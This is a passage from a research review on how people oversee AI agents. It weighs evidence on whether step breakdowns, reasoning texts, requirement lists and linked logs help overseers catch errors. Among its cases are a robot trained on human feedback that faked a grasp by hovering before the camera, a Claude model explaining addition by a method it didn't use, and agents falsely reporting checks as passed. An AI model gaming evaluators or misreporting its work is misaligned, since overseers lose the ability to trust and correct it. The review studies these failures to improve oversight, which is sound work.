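| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
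| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which showed the steps most prominently. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this reason at least once, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart can correctly show that the agent opened the right page, but the agent may have made its mistake when reading that page. Others accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence, sometimes without looking through all of it.

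The difference is uncertain because the samples were small: people gave 9 correct verdicts out of 23 with the flowchart and 15 out of 23 with the specification. Each design was also tested on different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. With the specification, people spent about a third longer on each answer and consulted the full record more often, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so an agent's own list of requirements might be worse.

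The third experiment was better controlled. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that kept the full record and added a list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared this interface with the original record alone. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The answers came from runs with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

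Accuracy was 73% with the original record and 77% with the new interface, a difference of only two verdicts out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came entirely from right answers. People accepted 22 of 24 with the original record and all 24 with the new interface.

When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence in the wrong verdict rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Both estimates are imprecise. The time saving could plausibly be zero, and the rise in confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

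The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, as the researchers suggest. They based the ticks on the agent's record, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported it as complete. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces, since people are unlikely to redo an agent's work in everyday use.

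Together, the second and third experiments suggest that requirements are better than a flowchart as a summary, perhaps because they give people something definite to check. There is no evidence yet that adding requirements to the full record helps people catch more errors.

Some disagreements were about what counted as correct. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. An assumption like this is easy to judge once somebody points it out, but hard to notice in a long list of clicks.

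### Steps that argue for an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested more directly whether reading a model's steps helps people reject its wrong answers. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some maths, physics and chemistry. Each judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could rarely solve these questions themselves.

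One of five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that a model wrote afterwards to support the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
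| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning texts make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. But in the paper's table, people who read the full text accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

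The two-sided explanation gave the lowest false trust, 40.9%, and tied with the full reasoning text for the most correct verdicts. It was also the only one to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points, but the improvement was about 7 percentage points on roughly 100 judgements per group, which could easily be chance. The idea is promising for oversight because an agent that had to argue against its own result might mention the missing price or the unusual assumption. It still needs testing on agents that take actions, which this experiment didn't involve.

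The helpfulness ratings are more worrying than the verdicts, because participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning text helpful. In 56.5% of cases, they rated the text as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and gave the correct verdict 56% of the time. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Confusing text seems to have made people suspicious, and their suspicion was often justified.

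People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases. But a different model wrote it after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it couldn't describe how R1 reached its answer. People were rating how plausible the argument was, and had no way of knowing whether it was faithful to R1's reasoning.

*Explaining Too Much?* (2026) found that people using a model that showed long, detailed reasoning performed worse when they saw the full text than when they saw only the answer. In every condition, people greatly overestimated how well they had done. The study links this overestimation to how pleasant the format was to use, not to trust in the model.

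### What developers do at work

People in an experiment know that their job is to look for mistakes, while developers who use coding agents have deadlines and their own work to finish. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its work afterwards, but rarely watched it while it worked.

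Several people checked the plan instead of the work, because they assumed that the agent had followed any plan that looked right. One said they look at the plan, mention anything they don't like and ignore what the agent does after that. This is risky because coding agents often abandon some of their planned steps.

The developers also relied on spot checks. One checked the names of new functions and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. The same developer compared the agent's summary with its stated reasons and took a match as a sign that the agent had done the right thing. But the agent wrote both, and its final report may leave out most of what it did. Others accepted code because it passed its tests, or trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding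 it looked fine.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that people have these habits because agents produce too much for anyone to check completely, so they have to settle for checks that are good enough, not because they are lazy. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. Some let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of serious code because colleagues relied on that developer to know what it did. Still, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, where skipping live monitoring is less risky.

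Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw the same pattern within a single task. Four software engineers asked a coding agent for a script to copy data between Excel files. Three read the conversation carefully while reviewing the plan, and the fourth skimmed it. Once the agent started working, two of the four looked around the room until it gave them a result or asked a question. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did.

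This is an illustration more than a measurement, because it involved only four people and an easy task. People don't need to know how many functions a working script has, and the one engineer who noticed a problem with the output kept correcting the agent until it was fixed. But checking only the output misses mistakes that aren't visible there. If the agent had also deleted a file it no longer needed, a correct spreadsheet wouldn't have shown that.

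Putting more effort into checking an agent's work doesn't always expose its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found defects varied greatly between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same, so they didn't seem to know when their checks had failed.

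Other evidence suggests that developers are more attentive than the interviews imply. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. People may overstate how carefully they watch, but Anthropic has also measured what users do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its measurements suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than newer users do, but also interrupt them more often. Experienced users may have learned when they need to pay attention.

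Approval records can't show how carefully people review plans. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. That rate would be appropriate if most of the plans were good, but engineers who barely read them could also have approved 82%. To tell the difference, someone would have to insert faulty plans and count how many the engineers rejected.

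### What people lose without the steps

People trust reasonable-looking steps too easily, but participants in the second Magentic-UI experiment had good reasons to object to hiding the steps and showing only the result with a list of requirements. One said that this specification tore the context apart, and another couldn't work out how to fit its separate items into a decision. The order of events also mattered to them. If the agent picks the wrong museum at the start, everything it finds out afterwards is useless, and someone who sees the steps in order can stop reading there.

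Some participants did use the steps to find errors. In a task involving reviews by people with children, one participant noticed from the sequence of decisions that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. A list of steps can reveal this kind of mistake because a necessary step is missing. It is much less useful when every step is present but the agent has done one badly. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the full record came first on average, although the whole group of 12 ranked it last for overall preference.

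Steps also give people places to intervene. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. These are preferences, but the trip to Japan offers some evidence that check-ins help. Approving actions one at a time gave people a chance to reject the wrong itinerary, and some did.

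*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) goes further and recommends arranging an agent's actions by goals and subgoals instead of chronologically. People could then respond when the agent's aims change, without approving every action. The recommendation is based on users' accounts of how agents had failed them, and nobody has yet shown that the arrangement helps people catch more errors. The paper also suggests showing screenshots or short video replays so that users can check how the agent did the task. In the pizza order, a picture of the cart would have shown two items where the text listed three.

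Developers may get the most from steps when they divide the work before the agent starts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed broke large jobs into small pieces that affected few files and that they could test separately. One explained that a function with a fixed input and an expected output leaves the agent little room for error. A developer can run such a function and compare its output with the one they expected, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

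## When has a tidy breakdown misled the people watching?

A breakdown can be short, clear and even accurate in its own terms, and still give people a false idea of what an agent is doing. This has happened in at least four ways. In air accidents, pilots misjudged what a named autopilot mode was doing. People training a robot hand approved of what only looked like a grasp. One language model described a method of addition that it hadn't used, and another, asked to explain an agent's behaviour, made up some of the reasons. We can't judge from these cases how often this happens, especially from the air accidents, which investigators studied because they had ended badly.

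### A mode name that hides what the aircraft is doing

An airliner's autopilot has named modes, much like the options of a hierarchical agent. Each has its own rule for moving the controls and its own conditions for ending. Pilots can follow the flight by reading the mode's name and target value, without watching every movement of the controls.

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148 was approaching Strasbourg at night, with no visibility. The captain had calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The Airbus A320 had two descent modes, which shared a knob and a small display window.

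| Mode | What the window showed | What the aircraft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | Descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed |
| Vertical speed | −33 | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute |

The aircraft started down at the right place, but at 3,300 feet per minute. It hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, after losing nearly 2,400 feet. In a normal descent, it would have lost about 600 feet in that time. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

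The official findings on the mode mix-up are more careful than popular accounts, which often treat it as settled. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but the commission of investigation couldn't establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. The commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode, because they forgot to change it or changed it badly, or set the wrong target value. It considered a fault in the control unit "very improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's later summary, *Airbus A320-111*, calls the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's wording.

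The commission couldn't go further because nothing had recorded what the displays showed. Fire had also destroyed the main flight data recorder's tape, so investigators reconstructed the descent from other recordings and simulator tests.

Whatever started the steep descent, the commission found that it could lead to an accident only because the crew didn't notice it. The vertical speed was four times what it should have been, the nose was abnormally low and the aircraft was speeding up. The commission listed several reasons why the crew missed these signs, in no order of importance. The pilots talked little and skipped many of the required checks. They changed their approach late, relaxed while the controller guided them, and then were suddenly busy and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The display suited normal flight but didn't warn them strongly enough of an error. The aircraft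 also had no ground proximity warning system.

The same captain had caught a similar problem seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet per minute and the captain overrode the autopilot. An experienced pilot could evidently recognise an abnormal descent, but only while paying attention to it.

Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in clear weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, summarises what happened. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so this mode made it start to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls engine power, into a mode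 called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at exactly the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing rapidly and its engines were still at idle. The crew realised at about 200 feet that it was too low and too slow, but didn't try to abandon the landing until it was below 100 feet. By then it could no longer climb away, and it struck a seawall. Three passengers died.

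The NTSB found that the probable cause had four parts: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew didn't monitor airspeed adequately, and they delayed abandoning the landing after they knew it was going wrong. It listed five contributing factors:

- The automatic systems were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.
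- The crew didn't follow standard communication and coordination when using those systems.
- The pilot flying had inadequate training in visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised that pilot inadequately.
- The crew were tired.

The mode was therefore only part of the cause, but the pilot seriously misunderstood it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation. According to KQED, Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed HOLD to do so. The name "HOLD" could easily suggest that the system is holding the speed, so it might not have alarmed the pilots even if one of them had noticed it.

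The two accidents involved different mistakes. The Strasbourg crew probably thought they had selected a different mode or target. At San Francisco, the pilot flying misunderstood what the automation would do after a change that nobody had noticed. A clearer number in the window could help with the Strasbourg mistake, but it wouldn't help a pilot understand what HOLD does.

Other airline pilots had similar misunderstandings. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft and six finishing a stage of their training. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot merely pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left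 out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

The pilots also had to predict which mode names would appear as the aircraft gathered speed. Only five predicted both of the important ones, while twelve predicted one and three predicted neither. One of the two was THR HOLD, which appears when a pilot can start moving the throttles by hand. The pilots were answering questions, and some might have coped better during a real aborted takeoff. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would think to do this if they didn't expect the throttles to move.

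In another test, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. People can easily miss a warning when the only sign is that something has disappeared. An interface that reports a failed step by leaving it out would have the same problem.

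In the study, experience didn't always correct these misunderstandings. Pilots could fly for years using a few familiar modes and rarely meet a situation that exposed what they didn't know. Remarks after the test included "I never knew that I did not know this." An overseer who uses an agent mainly for routine work could similarly misunderstand what the names of its skills mean and not find out.

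### A grasp that only looked like one

In the second case, observers could see the behaviour itself, and it still misled them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training agents on human judgments instead of a hand-written reward:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal.
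3. A program learns a reward function that best explains the person's choices.
4. The agent trains to get more of this reward, and the person judges new pairs of clips, especially those where the program is least sure which is better.

The method worked well on some tasks that are easier to judge than to define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took a person less than an hour. It practised for about 70 simulated hours, or nearly five minutes per judgment, so the learned reward had to judge the robot in the person's place most of the time.

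Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and evaluators mistook this for a grasp. OpenAI doesn't explain how the researchers discovered the problem, but they fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth.

The bad camera angle made a false grasp look real, and training made that mistake more likely to recur. Each time evaluators approved a false grasp, the learned reward for similar behaviour increased, so the robot's behaviour shifted towards whatever looked right from that camera. This didn't require any intent to deceive. If hovering is easier to learn than grasping and earns the same approval, training won't favour a real grasp.

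The example is simple and the fix apparently worked, but it shows that observers can misjudge whether an agent has reached a subgoal even when they know exactly what the subgoal is. A display that marked "grasp the object" as done based on the same judgments would have repeated the mistake. Splitting the task into "move to the object", "close the hand" and "hold the object" might not have helped either, because the evaluators would still have judged every part through the same camera.

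### An explanation of a method that the model didn't use

In the third case, the stated steps were a valid way to solve the problem, but the model hadn't used them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Claude model's explanations of its additions described the method children learn at school, including carrying the one. When researchers traced the network's computation, they found that one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two.

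To add 47 and 38 with the school method, you add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down 5 and carry the 1, then add 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. The other method has no step that corresponds to carrying the 1. One path might narrow the answer to the eighties, while the other gives the last digit, since a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 must end in 5, and only 85 fits both.

A reader would have no reason to doubt the school explanation, because every step is valid and the answer is correct. An action log can show that an agent never ran the tests it reported, but it can't expose this mismatch, because the model does the addition internally. The researchers could find it only by looking inside the network.

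The model may describe the school method because people explain addition that way in its training text, which contained nothing about how the model's own network adds. This would produce a false explanation without any intention to mislead. Readers also make up false accounts of how one step in a reasoning text led to another, but here the false account came from the model.

For a simple sum, the mismatch hardly matters if the answer is right, but it matters more if somebody uses the explanation to predict mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the one gets 75 instead of 85, and this can happen only in sums that need carrying. A network that misjudges the approximate size could get 75 or 95, and could make this kind of mistake in any sum. Someone who believed the explanation would check only the sums that need carrying and could miss mistakes in the others.

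The result is also limited to an explanation of addition that the network had done internally. It doesn't cover the steps a model writes out before it answers.

### A narrator that makes up the reasons

In the fourth case, a language model explains the behaviour of a separate agent. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, used a simulated search-and-rescue task in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. In some runs the agents explored every room before going back to help. In others they helped as soon as they found a victim or rubble, and in others they ignored both and moved in a fixed pattern.

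The researchers gave the language model three kinds of input. In their own method, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. They then gave the language model the tree's decision path, which is the series of tests (such as whether a certain room was unexplored) that led to the agent's current action. In the second method, they gave it examples of what the agent had done in various situations. In the third, they gave it only the current situation and action.

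The table shows how often the explanation identified the agent's overall strategy. In the first two columns, the agent's current action fitted both exploring first and helping immediately.

| What the language model received | Agent that helps immediately | Agent that explores first | Agent that moves in a fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Examples of past behaviour | 60% | 0% | 5% |
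| Current situation only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the decision path, the language model explained a rescue agent's behaviour as if the agent would try to rescue people as soon as possible. Its explanations were often right for agents that did this and almost always wrong for agents that didn't. It even gave sensible purposes to an agent that was ignoring the victims. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from only 20 explanations, but the differences are very large.

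The language model could also predict an action without identifying the reason for it. With examples of past behaviour, it correctly predicted the fixed-pattern agent's next action 65% of the time, because it detected that the agent kept moving north and south. It never identified the reason correctly. Someone who tested only the model's predictions would have overestimated how well it could explain the agent's behaviour.

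Zhang and colleagues had 40 participants compare pairs of the explanations and choose the more helpful one. Participants also saw what the agent did next, so they had some chance to spot a false explanation. Across 1,106 answers, they preferred explanations based on the decision path to those based on examples. Half of the example-based explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but these didn't do significantly worse against the decision-path explanations than the other half did.

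Two years later, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested whether people could detect the fabrications. Twenty-nine university students marked any false information or illogical reasoning they saw. Their marks had no statistically significant relationship with the actual fabrications, and the researchers concluded that people can't reliably detect them.

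That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean that the marks were unrelated to the inventions, but the reported standard error means the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 10. The students might have been useless at finding inventions or fairly good at it. The study does show that inventions had little clear effect on what they liked, since real inventions significantly affected preference in only one of the three comparisons between kinds of explanation.

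Some students said in interviews that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the accurate one. They reasoned that it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. They were judging whether the explanation made sense, but an overseer needs to know whether it is true of this agent.

The students also predicted the agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. They were significantly more accurate with decision-path explanations than with no explanation, with explanations based on examples, or with a plain list of the tests in the decision path. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher, but the paper's main text and appendix give these figures for different comparisons. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decision-path explanations and explanations by a human expert.

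The students' preferences didn't match these results. They liked explanations based on examples about as much as those based on the decision path, even though they predicted much less accurately with the examples. They also preferred the human expert's explanations, which didn't significantly improve their predictions.

The decision path also reduced inventions. In the 2023 tests, 0% to 15% of explanations based on the path contained inventions, depending on the agent and the situation, compared with 12% to 60% when the language model was given only the current situation. But the tree only imitates the agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations aren't guaranteed to describe the agent's actual decision process.

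### What more detail would have changed

In all these cases, people had a sensible expectation, and the description or picture fitted it. The pilots expected an ordinary approach, the evaluators expected a grasp, and a reader expects addition to involve carrying. In the 2023 search-and-rescue study, people often assumed, as the language model did, that the agents would help immediately. An obviously confusing account might have made these observers look more closely, but none of them were given one. Observers can also go wrong when every part of an account is true, because a harmful job can look harmless to someone who judges each piece alone.

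More detail might have helped at Strasbourg. After the accident, Airbus A320 displays began to show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "−3300" instead of "−33", which is much harder to mistake for "−3.3". But the crew had missed other signs of a steep descent, so the commission also wanted the main display to show the target value and make the vertical speed more noticeable. It noted that pilots had a detailed map of their horizontal position but no similar picture of their height above the ground. More detail on the map could have made this imbalance worse.

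At San Francisco, learning a fuller description of HOLD before the flight could have corrected the pilot's misunderstanding. During the approach, a busy crew could easily have missed a longer message. The NTSB called for simpler automation, better training and a low-speed warning suited to landing, since the existing warning was designed for cruising flight.

With the robot hand, the useful detail was depth, which the original picture hadn't shown clearly and a longer list of steps wouldn't have supplied. Asking the Claude model for a more detailed account of its addition would probably have produced the method taught in school, with more steps. Asking the search-and-rescue narrator for more detail would have left more room for made-up details. Researchers improved the narrator by giving it better information about the agent, not by asking it to write more.

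## What makes a breakdown something a person can check?

More detail helps an overseer only if it makes mistakes easier to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most accounts of how the AI reached its answer don't do this. In the paper's main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

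In this theory, even a false explanation can be useful. The Claude model's schoolbook account of adding 47 and 38 doesn't describe how the model got 85, but a reader can still use it to confirm that 85 is right. Fok and Weld limit the claim to single decisions. Someone who oversees the same agent for months also has to predict what it will do next, and a faithful account is more useful for that.

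### The evidence for cheap checking

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true without any explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. For example, they counted an AI's written arguments about long texts as uncheckable in one study but checkable in another where the arguments were interactive.

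*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people that varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer. A simulated AI recommended one of four exits from a maze and was right about 80% of the time. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze.

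People who saw the path accepted clearly fewer wrong exits in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In the 10 by 10 mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had expected the path to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

Another group received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", and accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no path. So a complete and accurate list of steps may not help if checking it takes too much work. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

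Checking was unusually reliable in these studies because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly went through a wall. An overseer gets no such sign when an agent reports passing tests it never ran. Fok and Weld also think that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation. For example, a valid path to one of three exits doesn't show that it is the nearest exit. Similarly, an agent's steps can show that it found a flight at the stated price, but not that no cheaper flight existed.

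The theory also predicts that people will check more carefully when a correct answer is worth more to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this when they paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. But in Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025), 52 people diagnosed a disease in pictures of invented creatures, with advice from an AI that was right for 28 of the 40 pictures. People who believed that the disease was deadly and that they could earn a larger bonus took longer, but they accepted more of the wrong advice. The results may differ because extra effort will eventually solve a maze, whereas looking longer at an ambiguous picture may only make people less sure of their judgement.

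People may also skip checks because their colleagues do. In a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, because the simulated people still copied others who used AI output unchecked. Making the checks visible to others did help. This is a reason not to assume that people will use a check just because it is quick, though a simulation isn't evidence about real teams.

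### An inspection with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 60 actions and a person needs 20 seconds to read about each one. Reading the whole run takes 20 minutes. If the run is divided into six subtasks, and the person can inspect the state each one leaves behind in 30 seconds, the inspection takes three minutes. If 70% of faults alter one of these end states and inspection catches 90% of those, the person finds 63% of all faults (0.70 × 0.90).

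The inspection misses the 30% of faults that leave every end state looking right. Some are side effects, such as an email that the agent should not have sent. Others come from how subtasks combine, as when one saves prices in euros and the next reads them as dollars. Another 7% do alter an end state, but the person overlooks them.

Whether a check is worth doing depends on the cost of a fault. Let p be the probability that a run is faulty, d the share of faults that the check finds, L the cost of a missed fault in minutes of somebody's time, and c the length of the check in minutes. The check pays for itself if

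p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one run in ten is faulty and, generously, that reading the whole run finds every fault.

| Cost of a missed fault | Best choice without the breakdown | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 48 minutes | Don't check | Don't check |
| 48 to 200 minutes | Don't check | Inspect the six end states |
| 200 to about 460 minutes | Read everything | Inspect the six end states |
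| Over about 460 minutes | Read everything | Read everything |

In the second row, the breakdown makes it worth checking runs that would otherwise go unchecked, so the overseer finds more faults. In the third row, it saves 17 minutes per run, but the share of faults found falls from 100% to 63%. That can be a sensible trade if the overseer knows about the drop. Finding six good end states lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 4%, so an overseer who treats them as proof that the run was sound would be wrong about 4% of the time.

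### Structures that run as written

One way to make a breakdown checkable is to have the software execute it. *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020) explains how behaviour trees do this for robots. The software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the top of the tree. Each part that receives the tick returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its parts in order and fails as soon as one fails. A selector runs its parts in order until one succeeds.

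The office robot's tree could be a selector with two sequences:

1. Is the battery below 30%? Go to the charger. Charge.
2. Go to the mail room. Pick up the parcel, trying up to three times. Go to the desk. Put the parcel down.

When the battery is charged, the low-battery test fails, so the selector moves on to the delivery. If the selector rechecks the battery at every tick and the charge falls to 29% on the way to the desk, the robot will turn towards the charger with the parcel still in its gripper. A person can work this out from the tree before the robot moves, and the prediction will hold if the software follows the tree and the skills work. A person can't rely on a language model's stated plan in the same way. Even with a tree, though, a skill can wrongly report success, for example when the gripper is holding a stapler instead of the parcel.

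Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, studied how practitioners experience behaviour trees. One of the researchers worked with a team at a Swedish car manufacturer once a week for three months. The team's previous tool had generated sequences of robot actions automatically, and a safety expert there said the reasoning behind them was hard to follow, which made risk assessments difficult. The expert said that with a behaviour tree, the team could add the requirements of operators and safety experts early.

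The researchers also surveyed 34 practitioners. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 79% agreed that behaviour trees make a robot's decision logic easier to read and understand, and 3% disagreed. In their own projects, 72% reported better understanding, 17% no difference and 10% worse understanding. These are the perceptions of people who had used behaviour trees. The study didn't test whether the trees helped anyone predict a robot's behaviour better or find more faults.

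The practitioners also described drawbacks. At the car manufacturer, even a short sequence with a few possible branches soon produced a very large tree. One participant thought trees suit predictable tasks but are too rigid for changing conditions, which need automatic planning. In the survey, 84% found it hard to decide how much detail to put in the tree. One respondent pointed out that someone working deep in one branch still has to keep track of conditions on the other side of the tree. A large tree may therefore be accurate but take too long to check.

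A language-model agent's plan can also be a program that the surrounding software runs. Plans enforced this way often helped agents solve more tasks, but the main benefit for an overseer is that approving the plan can limit what the agent does. If the plan is to copy a database table, check the copy and delete the original, the program can block the deletion until the check succeeds. A person can confirm this by reading a few lines of the program.

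If a program that copies a table checks only the number of rows, it will accept a copy that has the right number of rows but scrambled names. The program will also fail if somebody has renamed the table, even though an agent free to improvise might find it. Letting the agent rewrite the program would solve the renaming problem, but then a person would have to review every new version or give up the protection of using a reviewed program.

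### Claims linked to the log

Other designs let the agent work freely and make its record easier to check afterwards. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that links each part of a breakdown to the evidence for it. The program divides the record of a coding session into pieces, each with its original text and an identifier. It then groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of the user's request and the agent's actions and response. Because the program uses fixed rules instead of a language model, the grouping can't add events that aren't in the record.

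A language model, acting as a monitor, then reads the organised record and points out decisions the user should verify, with the evidence for each. Sun and colleagues tested eight models in this role on AgentMonBench, a benchmark of software tasks with three sets of 100 examples. The table gives the models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, first with the original material and then with the linked version.

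| What the monitor had to find | Locating the evidence | Identifying or understanding the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the code that incomplete instructions had left open | 0.39 → 0.48 | 0.35 → 0.40 |
| Changes to the code that contradicted the instructions but passed every existing test | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Decisions in real sessions that the user later objected to | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.42 → 0.47 |

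Linking helped on average in all three sets, but its effect on understanding was usually smaller than its effect on finding evidence. In the second set, monitors became much better at locating the changed code but only slightly better at saying what the change meant. The linked version also left many decisions unidentified, so a user who checks only what such a monitor flags would miss them.

The links were still useful in long sessions, where people most need help. For three of the models, the monitor found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of real sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Linking raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

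Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks based on real problems. In all five, Codex disclosed the main problem only with the added review. In one task, for example, the agent's checks of an online service passed only because they reused a saved response, so nobody had shown that the live service worked. Five chosen cases can show how the method works, but not how often it would help.

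The benchmark measures AI monitors, so it doesn't show that people would find more faults if they had the links. The best evidence about people comes from experiments with chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment, presented at a 2025 conference, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source links and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

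This fits the checking theory, but links also add reading, and people have to follow them up. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiments didn't always do that.

### Steps laid out for finding errors

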